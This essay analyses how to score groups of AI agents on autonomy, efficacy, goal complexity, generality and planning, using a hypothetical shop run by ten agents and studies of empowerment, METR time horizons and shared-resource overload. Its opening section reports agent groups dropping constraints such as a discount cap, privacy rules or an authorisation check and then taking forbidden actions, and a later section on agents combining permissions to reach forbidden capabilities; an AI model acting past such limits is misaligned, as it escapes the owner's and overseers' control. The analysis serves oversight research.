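Increasing repeat orders is a simpler goal than increasing them without giving anyone more than 20% off. A group that loses track of the limit may therefore be pursuing a simpler goal than the owner gave it. This is the case if the limit has no effect on anything the agents do. If they try to keep to the limit but add up the discounts wrongly, they are still pursuing the owner's goal, but doing it badly.

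An assessor can tell these cases apart by changing the constraint, much as Jørgensen and colleagues' test changes a group's circumstances. If the owner lowers the limit to 15% and no agent changes its behaviour, the limit is not part of the group's goal. Reading the agents' messages is less reliable. In Sun and colleagues' example, the missing approval still appeared in the text after it had stopped preventing anything. Conversely, when the researchers told the last agent to check for authorisation, forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the messages it received had lost the requirement.

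Dropping one constraint would usually leave a group at the same level, because the levels are broad. But GC.4 requires a system to balance and sequence its subgoals, while at GC.3 it can pursue them fairly directly. If the eight coders complete eight subgoals and nobody reconciles the results, the group is only at GC.3. The coordinator might have reached GC.4 by doing all the work itself with the whole task in view, so dividing a task could produce a group that scores lower than a single agent.

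*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which groups lost constraints with no attacker involved, including some constraints meant to protect people's privacy. A group that ignores a privacy rule has a simpler goal than one that follows it but is more dangerous, so a lower score would be a poor reason to supervise it less.

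## Impact on the world: direct action and combined effects

A group with a simple goal can still do a great deal of damage. Two of the published dimensions measure this kind of impact. Chan and colleagues define directness of impact as how much a system's actions affect the world without a human in between. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define efficacy as how much a system can change its environment, weighted by how consequential that environment is. A group can score higher on efficacy than any of its members because they combine different permissions or because their small actions add up.

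### The efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a table to determine a system's efficacy level. The rows grade how much the system can change its environment. A constrained system makes small, local and usually temporary changes, an intermediate one makes lasting changes to several parts of the environment, and a comprehensive one comes close to controlling it. The columns sort environments by type. A simulated environment has fixed boundaries and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the system affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment, the system acts directly on material objects, and the effects may be irreversible.

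| Degree of impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Constrained | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| None (the system only observes) | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

The columns leave out a common case, in which a system directly changes something real but not physical. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions. Electronic trades and changes to the shop's live site are both real, but neither needs a human or touches a material object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could operate other software directly, at E.3 and describe its environment as mainly mediated. But they distinguish environments by how long changes last, whether anyone can reverse them and how the changes affect other people. By those criteria, wrongly charging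 a customer's card is closer to a physical action than to advice. The last column below therefore covers any real environment that a system changes without a human in between.

### Empowerment as a measure of control

To measure the rows, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest empowerment, which *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) defines as the greatest potential causal flow from an agent's actions to what it later senses. In symbols, with $A$ for the action and $S'$ for the later state,

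$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $I$ is mutual information, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose among its actions. An agent with four actions has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of empowerment if the actions have four distinguishable results, and zero bits if they all have the same result.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose bands on a scale from 0 to 1, with constrained systems below 0.33 and comprehensive ones from 0.67 up. Empowerment in bits can exceed 1, so an assessor would first have to divide it by a maximum that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't specify. Bits also don't measure importance. Choosing among 1,024 button colours counts as 10 bits, while choosing whether to delete the customer database counts as 1. The columns of the matrix are therefore still needed to weight choices by importance.

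*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents a way to estimate empowerment from an agent's text. The method compares how well a model can predict later observations with and without knowing the agent's action. In two simple games where empowerment can be calculated exactly, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. Agents with more empowerment also tended to earn higher rewards on their tasks, although the method does not use goals.

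But Song and colleagues measure the influence of the actions an agent actually takes. An agent that always does the same thing in the same situation scores zero on this version, however drastic the action. Efficacy is about what a system can change, so the maximum over possible actions is a better measure of it.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) defines joint empowerment, which measures how much influence all the members' actions together can have on the resulting state. A group's joint empowerment is never lower than any one member's own empowerment, whereas a group can score lower than its members on autonomy.

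Whether a group scores higher depends on how its members' actions combine. Suppose a lamp is lit when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch belongs to a different agent. If one agent sets its switch at random, the other has no control over the lamp and its empowerment is zero. Acting together, the two have 1 bit of empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats the other agents' actions as noise that reduces each agent's control. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that agents can gain empowerment just by exchanging arbitrary messages, with no useful result. An assessor should therefore measure what a group changes outside itself and ignore the messages between its members.

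### When one agent acts through another

A coder in the shop reaches customers through the release agent. The definition of a mediated environment covers only human intermediaries, so the coder's effect on the live site doesn't fit in any column.

Although the coder itself changes only a test copy, its faulty payment form will charge real customers if the release agent publishes nearly everything. The simulated column can therefore understate the coder's impact. The mediated column would treat the release agent like a human go-between, since either can refuse. But a human go-between is a good reason for a lower level because a person keeps some control, and here no person has any. On Chan and colleagues' definition, the coder's impact is direct, which is right about human control but doesn't show how much of the coder's work the release agent publishes.

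A better approach is to choose the column by where the effects end up and whether a person stands in between. The row then depends on how much of the coder's influence gets past the release agent. Suppose the coder can submit any of eight designs. If the release agent publishes whichever one it receives, the coder decides which of eight sites customers see, so it has $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of influence. If the release agent accepts only two of the designs and otherwise keeps the old site, customers can see three versions, and the coder has $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits. If the release agent rejects every design, the coder has 0 bits.

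Van der Heiden and colleagues define transfer empowerment, a measure of how far one agent's actions could influence another agent's next action. To estimate it for the two agents in the shop, an assessor could send the release agent a variety of changes, some of them harmful, and record which ones it publishes.

The coder and the release agent then both get credit for the same change. This is harmless unless someone adds their levels together, which isn't meaningful on an ordinal scale anyway.

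### Combined access

A coder and the release agent can together put a new feature in front of customers, but neither can do it alone, because the coders can't publish code and the release agent can't write it.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves more generally that two agents may reach a forbidden capability by combining their capabilities, even if neither can reach it alone. The smallest case needs three capabilities and one rule, that the first two together unlock the third. This can't happen if every rule has only one precondition, because anything the pair can reach then traces back to a single capability that one agent already had, and that agent could have reached it alone. An assessor who checks only what each permission leads to by itself will therefore miss the danger.

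On the matrix, a coder scores E.2 because it can make intermediate changes in a simulated environment. The release agent can only publish, withhold or restore what others wrote, so its impact on the live site is direct but constrained, which scores E.3. The group scores E.4, higher than any member, because it can both build and publish lasting changes. If an assessor put the live site in the mediated column, both kinds of member would score E.2 and the group E.3, so the group would still score higher.

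These scores count only what each member can do by its own actions. If the release agent approves everything, a coder can change the live site almost at will. Counting effects that pass through the release agent would therefore put the coder at E.4 too, and the group would no longer score higher than the coder. The assessor should use scores based on members' own actions to find out what combining the agents added, but should include effects that pass through other agents when deciding how closely to watch a coder.

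### Accumulation

Combined access requires members with different permissions, while accumulation can happen with identical ones. Suppose the shop's server fails at more than 1,000 requests a minute and each of the ten agents sends 120. No agent comes close to the limit, but together they send 1,200. In general, if member $i$ contributes $x_i$ and the threshold is $T$, the group crosses it alone when

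$$x_i < T \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_i x_i > T$$

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) cites a case outside the laboratory in which web crawlers competing to download training data for language models accidentally took some small code-hosting sites offline. Harm can also build up gradually. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States, though each decision may have seemed unimportant.

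Agents can overload a shared resource even when it has enough capacity for the group to do its work. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as "competitive resource overreach", in which requests that are reasonable individually add up to more than the shared capacity. If 90 requests a minute were enough for each of the shop's agents, the server could have handled them all with capacity left over.

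A larger total does not always mean a higher level. Ten agents that each correct one spelling mistake have still made only minor changes.

### Agents competing for a limited resource

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies when agents overload a shared resource. In each round, seven agents separately decided whether to request one unit from a supply with capacity $C$, which Johnson varied from 1 to 6. If requests stayed within capacity, the agents that requested a unit gained a point and the rest lost a point. If requests exceeded capacity, the agents that held back gained and the others lost.

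The agents ran on very small language models, with 124 to 410 million parameters. A model read the number of requests in recent rounds as a list of digits and predicted the next digit. Software turned this prediction into a probability $p_{\text{LLM}}$ that demand would stay within capacity. The agent then made a request with probability

$$p_{\text{eff}} = p_i \, p_{\text{LLM}} + (1 - p_i)(1 - p_{\text{LLM}})$$

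where $p_i$ is its disposition to follow its model's prediction. If the model gives an 80% chance that there will be room, an agent with $p_i = 1$ makes a request 80% of the time and one with $p_i = 0$ only 20% of the time. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication.

| Level | Models | Dispositions adapt to rewards | Agents sense and join groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No |
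| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Diverse | No | No |
| 4 | Diverse | Yes | No |
| 5 | Diverse | Yes | Yes |

Johnson calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 and ran each of the other three levels 20 times for 500 rounds. At level 1, each agent chooses "request" at random with probability $C/7$.

When capacity was less than about half the number of agents, level 1 agents overloaded the resource least often and level 2 agents most often. With a capacity of 1, level 1 agents would overload it in about 26% of rounds by flipping their coins, while level 5 agents did so in 91.5%. When capacity was more than about 60% of the number of agents, level 4 and 5 agents almost never overloaded it. In groups of 7, 11 and 15 agents, the order reversed when capacity was about half the number of agents.

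Forming groups helped when the resource was scarce and hurt when it was plentiful. With 15 agents, it reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of 6 and increased it by 8.9 at a capacity of 10. Johnson attributes this to agents with similar dispositions making requests together. At level 5, seven agents usually split into two opposed groups of three and one agent on its own. The sum of the squared group sizes, which indicates how widely demand can swing, is then $3^2 + 3^2 + 1^2 = 19$, compared with $7^2 = 49$ if all seven act together. Smaller swings mean fewer overloads when capacity is low. With more capacity, the agents at level 4, which don't form groups, spread their requests even more evenly.

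The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. The levels add diversity, learning and grouping, but not better reasoning. Level 1 also has an advantage because its request rate is set from the capacity and the number of agents, neither of which the other agents know. Using a resource well also means using the available supply as well as avoiding overload. At a capacity of 6, level 1's coin flips produce six requests on average and overload the resource in about 34% of rounds. Level 5 agents make only three or four requests, so much of the supply goes unused.

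Johnson also reports that some agents benefit from the collective failure. At a capacity of 1, level 5 agents that follow their models' predictions won 84.2% of rounds. But the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, and an agent can win an overloaded round only by holding back. These agents therefore won without receiving anything in at least 75.7% of rounds.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran a similar game with commercial models, in which the agents knew the capacity and the number of players. With four agents and a capacity of 2, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents choosing by coin flip would have overloaded it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson suspect that agents that reason alike from the same history make the same choice.

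Model size may not be the cause, because the runs also differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in how the researchers added randomness. In games with three agents and a capacity of 1, cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%. Johnson cites the gap between larger and smaller models as evidence that the problem is not limited to tiny models. But the ratio of capacity to agents does not explain the gap, because four agents and a capacity of 2 give a ratio of one half, where Johnson's curves cross.

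Both papers report that "tribes" emerge, but they use the word differently. In Johnson's experiment, an added layer of software sorts the agents into groups, and Johnson leaves open whether agents would form them unaided. In Mori and Johnson's experiment, the agents could not communicate, and the tribes are three types of behaviour that the researchers found by clustering 154 agents from separate runs. The largest type, 48.1% of agents, made a request in about 85% of rounds.

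*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) provides better evidence of agents forming groups. The researchers placed 20 agents around a simulated bar that becomes too crowded when more than 60% of them go in. The agents formed groups by exchanging messages, but attendance still hovered slightly above the limit.

### Whether unintended effects make a group more agentic

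No agent in Johnson's game is trying to overload the resource, so it is unclear whether the overload should count toward the group's efficacy score.

There is a good case for counting a group's side effects as part of its efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define efficacy by causal impact and do not require an agent to have anything like human beliefs or desires. They place Waymo's car at E.4 partly because of its lasting effects on traffic, which are not its goal. If side effects count for one car, it seems arbitrary to ignore them for a group. Chan and colleagues also use the idea of agency to draw attention to systems that people don't fully control, and the crawlers were a clear example of such a system.

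The case against counting combined effects is that agenticness concerns the pursuit of goals. Thousands of thermostats that switch on together could overload a power grid, but few people would call them a highly agentic system. The crawlers, as a group, also could not have decided to slow down, whereas a car that is holding up traffic can at least take another route.

One way to partly reconcile the two views is to ask whether anything in the group can steer the combined effect. Johnson's seven agents could produce any total from 0 to 7 requests, which gives them $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of joint empowerment at all five levels. This figure measures what a coordinator could do by choosing all seven actions together. The game has no coordinator, so the figure doesn't measure what the agents can do as they are. The shop's group has a coordinator that could tell the others to send fewer requests,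 so the group's power over the server belongs in its efficacy score, even if it crashes the server by accident. The crawlers' outage is better recorded as combined impact, like the impact of the personnel, finance and IT agents.

A company could cross this line in an afternoon by connecting its separate agents to a coordinator, so a regulator would be unwise to ignore an effect just because nothing steers it yet. The remedies differ, however, because the shop owner can change the coordinator's instructions, while the operator of a code-hosting site has no single decision-maker to instruct and has to limit the total traffic.

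## Planning over long periods and range of tasks

How far ahead a system plans and how many kinds of work it can do are separate dimensions. Chan and colleagues grade the first as long-term planning, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade the second as generality. A group can also do a great deal of similar work at once, which is easy to mistake for long-term planning or generality. The crawlers that took code-hosting sites offline had a large combined effect, but none of them needed a long plan, and all did the same kind of job.

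Chan and colleagues define long-term planning to include both linked decisions and distant predictions, and a system can have one without the other. A coding agent that fixes twenty linked bugs in an afternoon makes many dependent decisions but doesn't look far ahead. If an agent forecasts next year's orders to set one discount, it makes a distant prediction without a series of linked decisions. Chan and colleagues don't define levels for either ability, so an assessor has to find another way to measure them.

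### Task length in human working time

The best-known candidate is the time horizon, which researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in 2025. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers time professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run an agent on each task six times. They then fit a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time $t$. One way to write it is

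$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the agent succeeds half the time.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, and an agent that succeeds typically finishes several times faster than a human. It is also a poor measure of prediction, since a person can make a forecast for next year in ten minutes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest task length as a measure of goal complexity, so an assessor who also uses it to score long-term planning would count the same evidence twice.

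Time horizons have grown quickly. Kwa and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes in early 2025. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide partly because METR had few long tasks. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, only 31 took eight hours or more.

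In November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, about twice as fast as Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to early 2025.

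Difficulty doesn't rise evenly with these hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. So a group with twice its members' horizon doesn't necessarily plan twice as well.

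Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. The November update added work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with companies' data on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

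METR reports time horizons for models but not for groups. The distinction isn't always clear, because METR sometimes runs a model in software such as Claude Code or Codex, which can start sub-agents.

A group could also have a longer horizon than its members without planning any further ahead, by making several attempts and keeping the best. METR's data suggest that this gain is limited. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent running on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate would be 50%. A group of such agents with unlimited attempts and a perfect way to check them would reach only about 67%, because more attempts don't help with tasks on which every attempt fails.

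### How a plan outlasts an agent's memory

An agent's working memory is the history that its model can process at once. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that limited memory severely restricts many language models' ability to pursue long-term goals. A group can work around this limit by keeping its plan in files that all members can read.

In the shop, the coordinator might keep a task list that shows what each task depends on, which coder has it and whether it is finished. A coder that finishes its part leaves the code and a handover note. The software then clears the coder's memory, and the next coder starts from the list, the note and the code. The agents could work on a loyalty scheme for three months this way, even if none of them remembers more than a few days. They could even continue with the same plan if the owner moved all ten of them to a newer model halfway through.

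Each handover can lose something, however. Suppose three coders work on the loyalty points in turn.

| | What the coder does | Its handover note |
|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 | Finds that customers keep their points after a refund if the site awards them at payment, so awards them after the refund period | "Points now awarded after 30 days because of refunds" |
| Coder 2 | Adds an email that tells customers when their points arrive | "Points awarded after 30 days, with an email" |
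| Coder 3 | Reads complaints about the wait and awards the points at payment again | "Points awarded at payment, complaints dealt with" |

All three notes are accurate, but the refund problem is back. The first note left out how Coder 1 found the problem, and the second left out the reason for the delay, so Coder 3 couldn't have known it was undoing a repair.

METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A note that records results but not failed attempts therefore leaves out much of what another agent would need to continue the task. Kim and colleagues found that groups can do worse than a single agent on sequential planning, and this loss of information may be one reason.

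Small losses add up if each agent rewrites the previous agent's note. If a fact has a 90% chance of surviving each rewrite, it has a $0.9^7 \approx 48\%$ chance of surviving seven. The agents could instead add to a shared log and never delete anything. Each agent might still miss 10% of the facts, but the next one could find them in the original entries. Eventually the log becomes too long for any agent to read in full, and the agents have to search or summarise it.

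A plan lasts because it is recorded in a log, and a single agent can keep a log without a group. *GPT-6 Astra* (Latent.Space, 2026) reports that, in testing, the model stayed coherent over billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) in a single agent's thread.

Whether the shop's group outlasts its coordinator depends on what counts as the same agent. If the coordinator restarts every week with an empty memory and a task list, an assessor could count twelve coordinators over three months, each with a one-week plan, and the group would outlast them all. The assessor could also count one coordinator whose memory includes the list. This second count seems better because IMDA treats memory as part of an agent, and the first would turn any single agent that restarts into a group. On the second count, the coordinator plans as far ahead as the group. The group would plan further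 ahead than every member only if no member's job covered the whole plan, as when separate coordinators for loyalty, delivery and the website each know only their own part.

### A search by 950 agents

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had discovered an enzyme system next to a repeating DNA pattern. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial system that became the basis of a gene-editing technique. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that about 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. If they all ran the whole time, they did $950 \times 21 = 19{,}950$ agent-hours of work. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about ten years to work that many hours.

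To see why this was not a ten-year plan, let $w_j$ be the time that step $j$ takes. The total work $W$ is the sum over all steps, while the length of the plan $L$ is the longest chain $c$ in which each step needs the result of the one before:

$$W = \sum_j w_j, \qquad L = \max_c \sum_{j \in c} w_j$$

The steps in a chain have to happen one after another, so $L$ could not exceed 21 hours in this search, however many agents took part. Those 21 hours might correspond to a longer task for a human, because agents work faster.

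METR makes the same distinction. It counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. It treats searching an enormous text for a few items the same way, because many workers could share the search. The DNA search was probably closer to this than to a single long project. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent spotted the repeats by eye.

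Having many agents still helps with a search. If each had a 0.2% chance of finding something and their chances were independent, 950 of them would have a chance of

$$1 - 0.998^{950} \approx 85\%$$

One agent working alone for the same 21 hours would almost certainly fail. It could search the same data if it had 950 times as long, so the group's advantage is speed.

How much the scientists guided the search is disputed. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". In the same announcement, Anthropic says it aims for a way of doing biology in which agents and humans collaborate at every step, though this may not describe the search itself. Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026) reports that researchers prompted the agents but the AI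 made the discovery mostly on its own.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, Hunt reports. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that the search had involved more human guidance than Anthropic suggested. According to *The New York Times*, Anthropic has said that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them.

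The group's scores depend on who decided which odd pattern to follow up. If a scientist did, a person made one of the decisions between search and discovery, so the agents' own plan was shorter and their autonomy was lower. The number of agent-hours would be the same in either case. To find out who decided, an assessor would need the scientists' instructions and a record of who chose each next step.

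### Levels of generality

The 950 agents also did not need a wide range of skills, since they were all searching DNA. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade this range on six levels.

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| G.0 Null | No task in any domain |
| G.1 Single speciality | One specific task, such as one game, with no transfer even to closely related domains |
| G.2 Task domain mastery | A set of closely related tasks, such as board games |
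| G.3 Multiple task domains | Tasks in several domains that need different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity |
| G.4 Majority of task domains | Tasks in most domains of human cognitive work |
| G.5 Fully general | All human cognitive tasks in all domains |

A system's generality level depends on how well it has to do a task for the task to count. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw on a definition of generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. When the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks, none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. If attempting a task were enough, current models might be rated G.4, because they can attempt most office work. An assessor who applied a lower standard to a group than to its members could make the group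 look more general than it is.

### Whether a group's range is the union of its members' ranges

If one agent can write Japanese and another can program, it is natural to say that the pair can do both. Write $D_i$ for the set of domains in which member $i$ reaches the required standard. The claim is that the group's set is the union of its members' sets:

$$D(G) = \bigcup_i D_i$$

This can overstate a group's range, because a group has to send each task to the right member and then use its answer. Suppose the shop adds a tax agent that answers 90% of tax questions correctly. The coordinator sends it 80% of these questions and uses 85% of its answers, so the group relies on the tax agent for $0.80 \times 0.85 = 68\%$ of tax questions. If the group gets 20% of the others right without it, its success rate is

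$$0.68 \times 0.90 + 0.32 \times 0.20 \approx 68\%$$

If the required standard is 75%, tax is within the tax agent's range but not the group's. Experiments have found that real groups sometimes fail to use their experts.

The union of the agents' individual ranges can also understate the group's range. Translating the shop's checkout page into Japanese without breaking it requires knowing both Japanese and programming. If the first agent can't program and the second can't read Japanese, the task is in neither agent's range, but they might manage it together by agreeing on which text must stay unchanged for the code to work.

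Combining the members' ranges of tasks adds little when the members are alike. Ten copies of one model with the same tools have the same range as one copy, even if that range is wide. Groups of agents with different specialties have more to gain, which matters for regulation because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider highly specialised agents unlikely to cause effects across several sectors, but a group of them could work in several at once.

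A group can also widen its range by recruiting new members. Latent.Space's testers found that GPT-6 Astra could direct sub-agents that run on other models. If a group can choose and start new members by itself, an assessor should count the domains they would add, subject to the same test of whether the group would use them properly.

### Scoring the shop on both dimensions

Suppose each coder's tasks take about two days, the release agent judges one change at a time, and the coordinator uses its task list to plan the three-month loyalty scheme. The coordinator also analyses sales, designs offers and writes the weekly summary.

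| | Longest plan | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| Each coder | Two days | G.2 |
| Release agent | One change | G.1 |
| Coordinator | Three months | G.3 |
| Whole group | Three months | G.3 |

The plan lengths are in calendar time, so an assessor can't compare them with METR's time horizons. Much of the three months may be spent waiting to see whether customers return. The generality levels describe the agents as the shop uses them, so a coder might well reach G.3 if given other tools and instructions.

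The group outscores its coders and release agent on both dimensions but only equals its coordinator. That would change if the owner replaced the coordinator with a sales analyst, a copywriter and a simple program that assigned tasks by keyword. Every agent would then be at G.2 or below, while the group could still be at G.3 if the program sent each task to the right agent. But the program might send a complaint that "points don't work at checkout" to the coder responsible for points when the fault was in the checkout.

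## Rules for combining members' scores into a group score

The shop's group scores the same as its coordinator on most dimensions, but higher than every member on efficacy and on the number of design choices it settles. Each of these comparisons required examining the whole group. An aggregation rule, which derives a group's score from its members' scores, would save that work if it gave the right answers.

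The table collects the scores so far and adds two. The release agent is at GC.1 because it pursues a single goal directly. The coordinator is at E.2 because it produces only tasks for other agents and a summary for the owner, so its own effect on the outside world is small and happens through a person.

| | Each of the eight coders | Release agent | Coordinator | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
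| Autonomy relative to nearest principal | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 | A.4 |
| Autonomy relative to any human | A.4 | A.4 | A.4 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.2 | E.3 | E.2 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.1 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.2 | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 |
| Design choices settled | 100 | 0 | 190 | 990 |
| Longest plan | Two days | One change | Three months | Three months |

### Rules that treat all members alike

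The simplest rules set the group's score to the maximum, minimum, median, mean or sum of its members' levels. Here is what each rule gives for the shop, with autonomy measured relative to the nearest principal.

| | Maximum | Minimum | Median | Mean | Sum | Group's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.3 | 23 | 4 |
| Efficacy | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 | 21 | 4 |
| Goal complexity | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 21 | 4 |
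| Generality | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 20 | 3 |

Using the highest member's score as the group's score gives the right result on every dimension except efficacy, but only because one agent plans the work and deals with the owner. The rule fails for the ten agents that put finished changes in a queue for the owner's approval. All ten are at A.4, so the rule would give the group A.4, but the group is at A.3.

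Taking the minimum of the members' scores doesn't suit any of these dimensions. For example, adding a spelling checker to the shop doesn't make the group's goal any simpler. The minimum would suit a property that a group has only if every member has it, such as keeping a secret.

The median mostly reflects how many coders there are. With one coder, the median autonomy level would be 3. With eight, it is 2, although the owner intervenes no more often. The mean has the same fault, and renumbering the levels can also change which group has the higher mean.

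Adding members' scores can give a total such as 23, which has no meaning on a scale that stops at 5. Sums work for some counts, such as the number of design choices, as long as no two agents make conflicting decisions about the same choice.

*Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) reviews which rules pick the same level however the levels are numbered, as long as the numbers keep them in order. If such a rule also treats all members alike and never lowers the group's score when a member's score rises, it must rank the members' scores and return the one at a fixed position, as the minimum, median and maximum do. The group therefore gets a level that some member already has, though on a scale with fixed ends the rule can also return the lowest or highest possible level. None of these rules can produce E.4 from a group of E.2s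 and an E.3.

A lookup table based on what the levels mean, such as "E.2 and E.3 together make E.4", would not avoid this result, because the same pair of scores can lead to different group scores. A coder and the coordinator are both at E.2, but for different reasons, and the release agent is at E.3. A coder and the release agent can build and publish a feature, which is E.4. The coordinator and the release agent have nothing to publish without a coder, so they stay at E.3.

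A different problem with adding ranks instead of levels is that removing one group can reverse the order of the others. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) gives an example with four countries and seven indicators. A country gets 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second and 1 for each third, and the totals are 13, 12, 11 and 6. If the assessor drops the country that came last and ranks the other three again, their totals become 6, 7 and 8. The same could happen when comparing four groups of seven agents role by role.

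### Role weights and interaction terms

A coordinator usually affects a group more than any one coder does, so a rule could give it more weight. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, score each agent's autonomy from 0 to 1 and weight it by how many others the agent influences, relative to the agent that influences the most. In their hospital example, three agents score 0.605, 0.505 and 0.560, with weights of 1, 0.67 and 0.33:

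$$\frac{0.605 \times 1 + 0.505 \times 0.67 + 0.560 \times 0.33}{3} \approx 0.376$$

The result is lower than any agent's own score because the formula divides by the number of agents instead of the total weight. Dividing by the total weight would give 0.564.

Even with that correction, no single set of weights suits every dimension. Counting only the coordinator gives the right level for the shop's autonomy, goal complexity and generality, but the wrong level, E.2, for efficacy. A weighted mean whose weights add up to 1 also can't exceed the highest member's score.

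A rule can exceed the highest member if it includes a term for what members achieve together. Such terms require a quantity that an assessor can meaningfully subtract, unlike a level. Let $v(S)$ be the number of new features that a set of agents $S$ can put in front of customers each week. The interaction between agents $i$ and $j$ is

$$I(i,j) = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\})$$

A coding agent alone delivers no features to customers, and neither does a release agent. If they deliver five features together, their interaction is 5. Leaving out interaction terms assumes that the parts neither help nor hinder one another. The OECD's handbook calls this assumption unrealistic for ecosystems and cites experiments in which several air pollutants together harmed plants far more than the sum of their separate effects.

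Terms for pairs can still miss effects of larger combinations, such as the three discounts that break the owner's limit only when a customer gets all of them. Including every larger combination raises the number of terms for ten agents from 45 to 1,013. To calculate the term for all ten, the assessor has to measure what they do together, which is already the group's score. Interaction terms can therefore help explain a group's result, but they can't replace testing the group.

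### Conditions that sound reasonable

Raising a member's level can lower the group's. Suppose the shop adds a guard agent that can watch changes to the live site but not affect them, which puts it at E.0. The owner then gives it the power to block changes, and its fixed program blocks everything except corrections to wording. The guard rises to E.3 because it now has a small, direct effect on the live site. The group falls from E.4 to E.3 because it can no longer publish new features.

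Adding identical copies of an agent shouldn't change a group's generality score, but it should raise the efficacy score when the agents' effects accumulate. For example, all ten of the shop's agents together can overload its server with their requests, though five can't.

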